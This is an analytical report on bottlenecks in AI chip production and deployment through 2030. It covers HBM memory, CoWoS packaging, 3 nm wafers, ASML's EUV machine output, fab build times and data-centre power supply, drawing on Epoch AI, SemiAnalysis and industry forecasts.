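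Estimating supply takes a different method for each component. TSMC reports its revenue from 3 nm wafers, which was $6.64 billion in that quarter. At $20,000 a wafer, that is 332,000 wafers, and if TSMC makes 90% of the world's total, the world made 369,000. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth between them. It estimates the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share, then checks the result against Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

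Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median with a 90% range. It considers the annual totals more reliable than the quarterly ones. The estimate of HBM use in the last quarter of 2025 is especially uncertain because it includes half-finished chips that Nvidia held in late January 2026, and some of their memory should probably be counted in 2026.

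Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The market research firm TrendForce put the four companies at 95% of HBM by value in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. SemiAnalysis estimated about 7% fewer TSMC 3 nm wafers that year than Epoch AI did. The checks on packaging are less independent, because Epoch AI compares its shares with those of SemiWiki, an industry site that also supplied some of Epoch AI's capacity figures.

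### Packaging ran short before memory

The researcher Alex de Vries quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who blamed the AI chip shortage on a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity in September 2023. Liu expected the shortage to last another year and a half, until about March 2025.

Epoch AI's estimates fit his forecast well. The four designers used 98% of world CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then dropped to 83% and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

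By contrast, the four designers' share of the world's HBM rose from 64% to 68% in 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth. Part of the rise came from the loss of Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect. The rest came from the designers making more chips and putting more memory on each. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and a B300 has 288 GB. Nvidia's share alone rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025.

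Spending on components rose accordingly.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Four designers' share of world supply, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 87% |
| Leading-edge logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 10% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | – |
| **Total** | **$22.0 billion** | **$52.1 billion** | |

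HBM accounts for about $19 billion of the $30 billion increase. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, published in March 2026, gave slightly different shares for 2025, with over 90% for packaging and HBM and about 12% for logic. It assumed a longer delay between making a logic wafer and selling the chip, and treated inventories differently. These choices move the results by a few percentage points, far too little to change the order.

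Memory's share of the four designers' component costs also grew, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Allowing for uncertainty about memory's cost, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which don't overlap, so the rise is probably real. But cost is a poor measure of scarcity, because an expensive input can still be available to anyone who pays.

### How packaging caught up

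TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a higher TrendForce estimate of 120,000 to 140,000.

Chip designers can also use packaging suppliers other than TSMC. SemiAnalysis points out that contractors such as ASE and Amkor can do some of this work, and that Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Google and Amazon have begun to adopt Intel's EMIB for some of their chips. EMIB connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the base, while CoWoS normally puts one large silicon layer under all the chips.

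According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC also plans its packaging lines around the 3 nm wafers it expects to have, since extra lines would sit idle. So packaging capacity may look sufficient partly because logic wafers are scarce.

Packaging isn't abundant, though. TrendForce put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% in early 2026 and expected it to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only 84% of capacity in late 2025. Other customers may have used most of the rest. Buyers may also have ordered packaging for chips they couldn't get memory for, which would inflate the measured gap.

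### What a share of supply can prove

If the four designers already take 90% of an input, outbidding every other buyer would let them make only 11% more chips (1 ÷ 0.9). Their 87% share of packaging would allow 15% more, while their 10% share of logic would allow ten times as many. The designers therefore needed new packaging and memory lines to make many more chips in 2025, but not new logic lines.

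A high share is weaker evidence that factories were running at full capacity for HBM than for packaging. Epoch AI measures packaging supply by capacity, so a 99% share means that almost no line stood idle. But it measures HBM supply by sales. If memory makers had left a third of their HBM lines idle, the four designers' share of sales would have been just as high. The case that HBM was short in 2025 therefore also depends on the fact that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

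The overall share of 83% covers two versions of the process, so it can also hide a shortage of one of them. In mid-2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips needed the newer version, CoWoS-L, which remained in short supply while stocks of the older CoWoS-S built up.

A low share is harder to interpret. Other industries were using the remaining 88% to 90% of logic wafers, and a component count can't show how many they would give up at a given price.

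Logic wafers aren't interchangeable either, since a chip designed for TSMC's 5 nm lines can't simply move to its 3 nm lines. This mattered little in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four designers used about 380,000 of the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers made that year. Even if all 380,000 had come from the 5 nm lines, they would have been about 16% of 5 nm output. It matters much more in 2026, because the designers are all moving to 3 nm at once.

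### The squeeze on 3-nanometre wafers

Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm wafers, and Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek already made phone chips on those lines. In a model published in March 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 86%, AI chip designers could get only 16% more chips by outbidding every other buyer, about the same headroom as packaging had in 2025.

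These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%. SemiAnalysis counts only 3 nm wafers, and it includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. The 2027 figure is also a forecast that depends on how much TSMC builds and what its customers order. Some phone makers were planning to move to 2 nm anyway, so part of the increase doesn't come from AI companies outbidding them.

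TSMC can do little to increase output quickly. SemiAnalysis expected it to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to fall short of demand for two years, because it first has to build more factory space.

SemiAnalysis estimates how many more AI chips TSMC could make if phone companies gave up some of the 437,000 wafers they are expected to receive in 2026. Moving 5% of those wafers to AI chips would be enough for about 0.1 million more Rubin chips or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7, and moving 25% would be enough for about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs. Phone makers might well release some wafers, since expensive memory is pushing up phone prices and SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would fall by a low double-digit percentage.

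At Dylan Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt for Rubin, the two cases come to about 0.4 and 2 gigawatts. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the larger case would be a useful but not transformative addition. TSMC can move wafers from phones to AI, but the larger case would also need about 340,000 more memory wafers, at Patel's figure of 170,000 per gigawatt, and TSMC can't supply those.

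### Why HBM uses up so many wafers

HBM stores data in the same kind of cell as ordinary DRAM, but each wafer yields far fewer usable bits. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, rising to nearly four times with HBM4, which went into volume production in 2026, and higher still with its successor, HBM4E.

One reason is that the chips are larger. HBM needs a very wide connection to the processor, and vertical wires have to pass through every layer of the stack. Both take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. Another reason is that stacking can fail. If each layer had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, a 12-layer stack would work 89% of the time, and each failure could waste a dozen good chips. Choi Jeong-dong of the chip analysis firm TechInsights gave a similar explanation at a seminar, citing larger chips, stacking and testing (박,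 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*).

Speed requirements reduce usable output further. Nvidia and others want each HBM4 connection to carry about 11 gigabits per second, and SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were struggling to reach this at acceptable yields, with Micron behind SK Hynix and Samsung. Nvidia also has to certify a supplier's HBM before using it. TechSoda argues that certification now matters more than capacity, since Nvidia approved three HBM4 suppliers in June 2026 but was expected to buy 60% to 70% of its Rubin memory from SK Hynix. Certification explains which memory maker gets Nvidia's orders better than it explains the shortage, because an approved supplier still needs wafers.

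Because of the wafer penalty, a fall in consumer demand would add fewer bits of HBM than it frees of ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, which is about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. But the wafers that hold that much ordinary DRAM would hold only a third or a quarter as much HBM. HBM supply would therefore rise by about 20% to 27%, if makers could convert the lines and stack the extra chips.

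SemiAnalysis thought consumer shipments were more likely to fall by 10% to 15%. By the same arithmetic, a 10% fall would free enough wafers for 8% to 11% more HBM. This may overstate the gain, since SemiAnalysis believed memory makers had already planned for a fall of that size.

From the same figures, HBM works out to only about 9% of DRAM demand in bits but 22% to 28% of the wafers, which is why ordinary DRAM is short too. AI servers are also using more ordinary DRAM. Each main processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. By early 2026, ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so suppliers had less reason to switch lines to HBM. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, CSIS, 2026) reports that the shortage has led US companies to consider buying Chinese memory chips.

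### Memory or logic in late 2026

In the March model, both memory and 3 nm logic are in short supply, and logic may be the biggest constraint. Newer evidence points more towards memory. On SK Hynix's October 2026 earnings call, managers discussed customers' move from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks. They explained that customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

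Spreading the same memory over more accelerators takes more logic wafers and more packaging, so a company that was mainly short of logic would instead put as much memory as it could on every chip. The managers work for a memory supplier, and shorter stacks are also easier to make, so memory scarcity may not be the only reason. The managers also said that denser chips in HBM4E would make up for much of the lost capacity per stack.

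AI chip output has kept growing despite the shortages. Epoch AI estimates that TPU shipments through Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips.

### How long the memory shortage could last

Suppliers now expect the memory shortage to end much later than they previously did. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay tight through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025)). A year later, it expected demand for memory generally to exceed supply through 2030 (Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026)). Around the same time, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said he expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 (Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028* (2026)).

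Memory makers profit when customers expect a long shortage, so their forecasts warrant some skepticism. But outside forecasters mostly agree with them through 2027. The International Energy Agency expected the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of that year, as Patel and Singh note, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027. Forecasts for later years differ. In March 2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026), published by the research firm Counterpoint, gave 2028 as the likely turning point, while some other analysts were already predicting a shortage through 2030.

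SK Hynix also says that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Its signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the claim depends on deals still under negotiation. Buyers who expect to get only part of what they request have a reason to ask for too much, so true demand is probably less than twice supply. The contracts require deposits, though, which should make customers more careful about what they sign.

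SK Hynix's M15X memory plant in Cheongju should reach full output by the end of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*), and its first plant at Yongin is due to start up in 2027. CSIS judged in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that the company's new plants were unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Micron may not add meaningful capacity until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*).

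SK Hynix plans to open the cleanroom at its new Indiana site in the second half of 2028 and to start volume production of HBM4E there in the third quarter of 2029 (The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026)). The site is a packaging line, which turns DRAM into HBM stacks, so it will increase HBM supply only if factories elsewhere make enough DRAM wafers to supply it.

Dan Kim of TechInsights estimated that adding a memory factory takes more than three years, so companies can do little now to change supply before 2029 except speed up plants already under way. SK Hynix has moved its Yongin construction schedule forward by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet projected AI demand (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

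But the company plans to put up the shells early, then open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Its building announcements are therefore better read as the most capacity it could add than as a forecast of output. This caution should also reduce the danger of a glut, which *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), another CSIS analysis, raises as a risk of the current investment boom. Memory makers have created gluts before by building during a shortage and opening the new plants after demand had slowed.

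## Ceilings worked out from factories and lithography machines

A new memory or logic factory needs lithography machines to make chips, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel used this constraint to estimate that the world could add at most about 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year by 2030, ten times what he expected the United States to add in 2026.

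### Counting passes

To print one layer of a chip, a chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light on it through a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines then add or remove material, and the wafer comes back for the next layer. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 exposures. About 20 use EUV, and the rest are done on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength.

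At 20 EUV passes per wafer, Patel's 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips need 1.1 million passes. He puts the total at about 2 million once he adds the 5 nm wafers and the 170,000 memory wafers. The difference is roughly five passes per memory wafer.

He assumes that one machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. This gives 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours, or about 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5. The ceiling is

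gigawatts a year = machines × AI's share of them × passes per machine per year ÷ passes per gigawatt.

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. If all of them were used to make AI chips, they would support about 200 gigawatts a year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of that ceiling. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much, and Elon Musk has talked about putting 100 gigawatts a year into space. These add up to 256 gigawatts a year, not counting the chips needed for phones.

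### How far the ceiling moves

The table changes one assumption at a time. It uses the unrounded 3.4 machines per gigawatt, so the first row is slightly above 200.

| Assumption | Ceiling (gigawatts a year) |
| --- | --- |
| Patel's figures | 207 |
| AI gets half of the machines | 103 |
| Only the 600 machines in place when 2030 begins | 177 |
| Each machine is 13% faster | 234 |
| Each machine is 43% faster | 297 |
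| 25 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 182 |
| 16 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 233 |

AI's share matters most, and it is also Patel's most generous assumption. The third row corrects his count, because a machine that ASML ships in 2030 adds little to that year's output. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and reassembles them there, which takes many months.

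The speed of the machines is the least certain number. In an April 2026 video interview, ASML (2026) rated its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. It expects 260 from the next model around 2028 and 330 by 2031, which are the 13% and 43% gains in the table. If every machine processed 230 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be about 635 gigawatts.

Part of the gap exists because many of the machines are older and slower, and Patel said he was ignoring improvements in speed for simplicity. Speed also depends on the layer, since one that needs a heavier dose of light than the rating assumes will go through more slowly. ASML's path to 330 wafers an hour relies on a 1,000-watt light source, about twice today's power.

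The industry's wafer output suggests that 75 wafers an hour is a more realistic rate than 230. Epoch AI estimates that the industry made about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025. Even at 20 passes each, which is probably too many for the 5 nm wafers, they would need 76 million passes. That is about half of what 275 machines can do at 75 wafers an hour, which leaves the other half for memory, development work and idle time. At 230 wafers an hour, it would be 15%. Memory takes some of the rest, but chipmakers would be unlikely to queue for machines that cost $300 million to $400 million if the ones they had were mostly idle.

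The number of passes per wafer could rise or fall. Newer processes tend to need more lithography, but ASML's newest machines, called High NA, print finer patterns in a single pass. ASML says customers have reported replacing three masks with one. At that ratio, two passes could replace six of the 20 EUV passes, leaving 16.

The amount of computing possible under a ceiling in gigawatts also depends on how efficient the chips are. If chips keep getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, a gigawatt of 2030 chips will do nearly four times as much arithmetic as a gigawatt of 2026 chips. The 2030 chips may also need a different number of wafers per gigawatt, so Rubin's wafer requirements are only an approximation.

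### What ASML plans to build

ASML has raised its production plans above the path Patel assumed. In April it planned at least 60 machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027. By July, ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That comes to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel thought that even very aggressive expansion would get ASML only a little past 100 by the end of the decade. ASML would reach that level two years earlier if it commits to the 2028 increase.

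The 30% is growth in the number of standard EUV machines made per year, excluding High NA machines. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen explains that 30% more machines in 2027 means about 45% more wafer capacity, because that year's models are faster. The 45% is growth in the capacity added each year, and the new machines join several hundred already in use. If chipmakers have about 340 at the end of 2026, another 85 will add 25% to total capacity, plus any gains from faster models and upgrades to old machines.

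In July, Dassen called 85 machines a fair balance between what customers wanted and what ASML's suppliers could do. But three months later, the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for ways to expand capacity beyond the second 30% increase. Some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

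AI computing won't necessarily run into the EUV limit in 2027, because the shortfall is for chips of every kind and AI companies can still grow by taking a larger share. The table below shows how long that could last. It starts from the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 and assumes that annual additions grow 1.8-fold a year, the rate implied by recent chip sales and efficiency gains. It also assumes that ASML follows its July plan and then stays at 110 machines a year.

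| Year | New AI capacity (gigawatts) | EUV machines needed | Machines in place at start of year | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 20 | 68 | 275 | 25% |
| 2027 | 36 | 122 | 340 | 36% |
| 2028 | 65 | 219 | 425 | 52% |
| 2029 | 117 | 395 | 535 | 74% |
| 2030 | 210 | 710 | 645 | 110% |

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. In the table, AI needs between half and three-quarters of the world's machines in those years, so his date looks about right if phones, PCs and ordinary servers keep a substantial share. Starting from a worldwide figure would bring the date forward. Faster machines would push it back only slightly. If every machine processed twice as many wafers, AI's needs would exceed the world's supply in 2032 instead of 2030.

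More machines wouldn't raise the ceiling much by 2030 either. With 110 a year in 2029 and 2030, there would be about 755 by the end of the decade, and the ceiling would be 223 gigawatts. If ASML managed 30% growth every year through 2030, there would be about 860, and the ceiling would be 255 gigawatts.

Money doesn't seem to be limiting ASML. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, against roughly $50 billion for the gigawatt itself, so AI companies could afford to pay far more for them. Floor space isn't the limit yet either, since Fouquet said both 30% increases would fit in ASML's existing cleanrooms, which leaves its suppliers as the likely limit. The light source comes from San Diego and hits each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times. Zeiss in Germany makes the optics, about 18 curved mirrors per machine, each with many near-perfect thin layers.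 Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and training more takes a long time.

He also blames caution. Suppliers remember earlier busts, and each company in the chain tends to build less than its customers ask for. A ceiling set by caution is easier to raise than one set by mirrors, because companies can change their minds. ASML has raised its plans repeatedly since April, which suggests that some already are.

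### Why a factory takes years

Patel expects the main limit on chip output through 2027 to be cleanrooms, the sealed halls where chipmakers work on wafers, because there aren't enough of them to hold more machines. He says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one. Amazon has built data centres in eight months, though builders can only go that fast where power is available.

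A data centre mostly houses equipment that arrives finished, whereas a chip factory's building is part of the manufacturing process. The air has to be almost free of particles, and fans replace all of it every three seconds. The chipmaker then has to install machines from many suppliers and tune thousands of steps until enough of the chips work, so a factory that has its machines may still need a long time before it can sell chips.

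Deciding to build a factory can take as long as some stages of construction. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. According to Patel, it was already clear in 2024 that models which reason at length would need much more memory, but that need took about a year to show up in prices. Memory makers then took another three to six months to start building, which is part of why their new plants open so late. In the meantime, they are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron bought a plant in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips.

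TSMC has the same problem with logic. When Google asked for more 3 nm wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026 and turned the discussion to 2027. On the July call, Fouquet said logic customers were adding capacity at 3, 4 and 5 nm, ramping up 2 nm quickly and planning for 1.4 nm. TSMC is by far the largest of those customers. If a new factory takes two to three years, as Patel says, one that TSMC decided on in October 2026 would open between late 2028 and late 2029.

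The existing 3 nm lines give a much lower ceiling for now. Epoch AI's estimate of 369,000 wafers in the third quarter of 2025 comes to about 1.5 million a year, enough for 27 gigawatts of Rubin if every wafer went to AI. The 275 EUV machines of the time could have supported about 80 gigawatts of chips. So an EUV ceiling can rule out a plan such as 300 gigawatts in 2030, but it can't show whether memory, factory space or power will limit the industry to far less.

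It is harder to tell whether buildings or machines will be short in 2027. ASML says it can't fill all its orders for that year, which seems to contradict Patel. But its customers have to order long before they need a machine, and a company that expects a shortage has a reason to order even earlier, so some of the machines they want for 2027 may be for buildings that open in 2028.

### Ways around the machines

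People have predicted hard limits on AI computing before, and the industry has often found a substitute. Here, Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can avoid EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, is only about three times slower at 16-bit arithmetic than a Blackwell-generation chip, and part of that difference comes from chip design rather than the manufacturing process.

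Patel replied that the loss from using an older process is larger than the drop in arithmetic speed. Large models run across many chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older process fits less on each chip, so more data has to travel over the slower links. He said, for example, that Blackwell chips run some Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation does when each user gets 100 tokens a second.

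This example is weaker than it sounds, because he also said that both generations use the same process. The 20-fold gap must therefore come from design and networking, and a new 7 nm chip could copy some of those improvements. Patel accepts this, but thinks that some of Rubin's features can't be reproduced at 7 nm.

A gigawatt of 7 nm chips made with DUV machines would avoid the 1.1 million EUV passes that a gigawatt of Rubin needs for its 3 nm logic, but would still need most of the other 0.9 million for its memory. If EUV machines were the only limit, the 7 nm chips would be worth making if they did more than about 45% of the work of a gigawatt of Rubin. They would also need more power and more DUV machines for the same work. ASML is short of DUV machines too. It plans the same percentage increases for its immersion models, the most advanced DUV machines, as for EUV, starting from about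 130 in 2026.

Memory makers could also use less EUV. Fouquet said in July that they are adopting more of it because one EUV exposure costs less than several DUV exposures, so they could go back to DUV if EUV time became expensive enough. 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically, would produce many more bits per EUV pass, but chipmakers would have to re-equip their factories to make it. Patel expects it around the end of the decade.

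Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would also save wafers, since HBM uses so many of them per bit. But a stack of HBM4 delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge delivers at most about 0.13 terabytes a second, so most of the processor would be idle, waiting for data. Patel thinks few customers would accept slower answers for a lower price.

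Samsung and Intel can relieve the shortage at TSMC, but they need the same machines, and Patel's figure of 700 machines already includes theirs. Intel is further along with High NA. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses it on some layers of processors already on sale, with yields that match those of the standard machines. TSMC considers High NA too expensive, according to an analyst on ASML's July call. Fouquet answered that it will become cheaper than repeated standard passes once the machines mature. Until TSMC adopts High NA, needing fewer passes will do little for the production of most AI chips.

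China may have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but Patel doubts it will be able to make many by then. He also thinks a simple new technology is very unlikely to replace EUV this decade, though a few companies are trying to produce EUV light with particle accelerators.

The most ambitious proposal is Musk's Terafab, a factory that would make a million wafers a month, more than any existing factory. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two. He is much more doubtful about the manufacturing process, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel have learned over decades, and he thinks Musk is wrong that the factory could work with dirtier air. If all the wafers were 3 nm logic, they would take 240 million EUV passes a year, which would require about 400 EUV machines. ASML's July plan, with 2029 output held at 110 machines, would produce 370 from 2026 through 2029 for all its customers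 combined.

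## Site records and grid data: electric power

More chips add computing capacity only if there is power to run them. Outsiders can study power more easily than wafer capacity, because data centres need public permits and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Published figures measure very different things, so they range from about 30 gigawatts for all AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 to about 600 gigawatts for proposed US data centres seeking power.

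### From one chip to a whole site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 to get its IT power, which includes the rest of the server and the network. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for others, to get total power, which adds cooling and electrical losses. A 1,200-watt chip therefore needs about 2,900 watts at a site run by a smaller company.

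Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI, provides a check. Crusoe disclosed that each of the eight buildings holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 megawatts, or 2,940 watts per chip. Some of the six estimates come from Epoch AI's own models, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears.

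Companies often quote a site's power without saying whether they mean IT power or total power. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County is a 1.4-gigawatt site by IT power and a 2-gigawatt site by total power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI reached its 30-gigawatt estimate by multiplying the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover all other power use. The result is about the peak demand of New York State, but it assumes that every chip sold is running at full power at the same time. If only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were installed, they would have needed roughly 18 to 24 gigawatts, or slightly more, since the uninstalled chips were the newest and most efficient.

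For its site records, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the equipment inside. At a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates can also be badly wrong, as when Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

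The database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing (range 30% to 79%), which would put total power worldwide between 25 and 65 gigawatts. Epoch AI uses chip sales to calculate the 46%, so the worldwide figure doesn't confirm the estimate from chip sales.

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that annual electricity use by data centres of all kinds will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so these figures are averages of 55 and 108 gigawatts. The IEA expects AI data centres' consumption to triple in those five years, or grow about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. It says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely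 in the near term. The forecast therefore already assumes some supply limits, so citing it as evidence that AI won't run short of power would be circular.

In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the US utilities' research institute and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, up from 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. Their model uses

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

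If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year and runs get 10% to 20% longer each year, the power a run needs grows 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year. From 2018 to 2025 it grew about 2.2-fold a year, partly because run length was increasing faster. Runs now last more than 100 days, and competing developers are reluctant to make them much longer. Small differences in starting power and growth rate lead to large gaps within a few years. At 2.2-fold a year, 100 megawatts becomes about 5 gigawatts in five years, while 150 megawatts growing 2.5-fold a year becomes about 15 gigawatts.

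No single site is close to that size. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will have about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2029. A run in the forecast range would need more power than that, though a developer could spread it over several sites.

The same work put total AI capacity in the United States at 5 gigawatts in August 2025, and found more than 100 gigawatts worldwide plausible by 2030. It assumed that the US has half the world's capacity, which implies about 10 gigawatts worldwide in August 2025. Epoch AI later used chip sales to calculate about 30 gigawatts for the end of that year. Capacity can't have tripled in a few months, so most of the difference must come from the methods. Starting from 30 gigawatts, the yearly additions in the lithography example (20, 36 and 65 gigawatts) would take the world past 100 in 2028.

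### Why queues overstate demand

Before a data centre can draw power from the grid, the grid operator studies whether the grid's lines and power plants can supply it. Requests awaiting this study form a queue. In October 2025, data centres were asking to connect 143.5 gigawatts of demand in Texas, while the record demand on the state's main grid, from all customers, was 85.9 gigawatts (Works in Progress).

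Much of this demand will never exist. Joining a queue has traditionally cost almost nothing, so developers apply before they have a customer and apply in several places for the same project. According to Goldman Sachs, they then go ahead only with the most favourable site. A company that wants one 1-gigawatt data centre and applies to four utilities adds 4 gigawatts to the queues. Slow queues make this worse, because developers who expect to wait for years have more reason to try several places at once.

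Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. That rate appears to describe power plants, so it is only a rough guide for data centres. If the same share of the 600 gigawatts of US proposals looking for power were withdrawn, about 170 gigawatts would still remain, more than five times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Real projects also inflate the numbers, because they often request a larger connection than they need at first and fill their buildings gradually. Once AI data centres are running, their average use is typically only 60% to 80% of capacity.

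Construction progress is a better guide than paperwork to when data centres will open. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* cites a forecast by the research firm IIR Energy that 37 gigawatts of US data centres would open in 2027. By early August 2026, developers had not started clearing land for about 20 of those gigawatts. A typical project takes about 18 months from land clearing to opening, so most of those sites can't open before 2028. SynMax, which tracks construction from satellite images, expects only a little over 20 gigawatts to open in 2027.

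### The case that power is the limit

The grids where companies most want to build are running short of power. PJM, the largest US grid, stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it failed to buy enough future generating capacity to cover its forecast demand, even though the cost of its capacity auction had risen from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, forecasts that it won't have enough power for summer 2028.

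New power plants also have to wait in line to connect to the grid. The median developer that signed a connection agreement in 2023 had waited 34 months for it, and grid upgrades came after that. Equipment is also in short supply. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes the market as a supply crunch. The evidence on transformers is thinner. The IEA warns that AI will test the supply chains for transformers and other technologies, because the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists shortages of grid equipment among the causes of delay.

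Local opposition can stop a project that has secured both power and equipment. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres while SoftBank was clearing land there for a Stargate site. Utility Dive reports that many gigawatt projects stall before construction starts, partly because more regions are passing laws to slow data centre growth.

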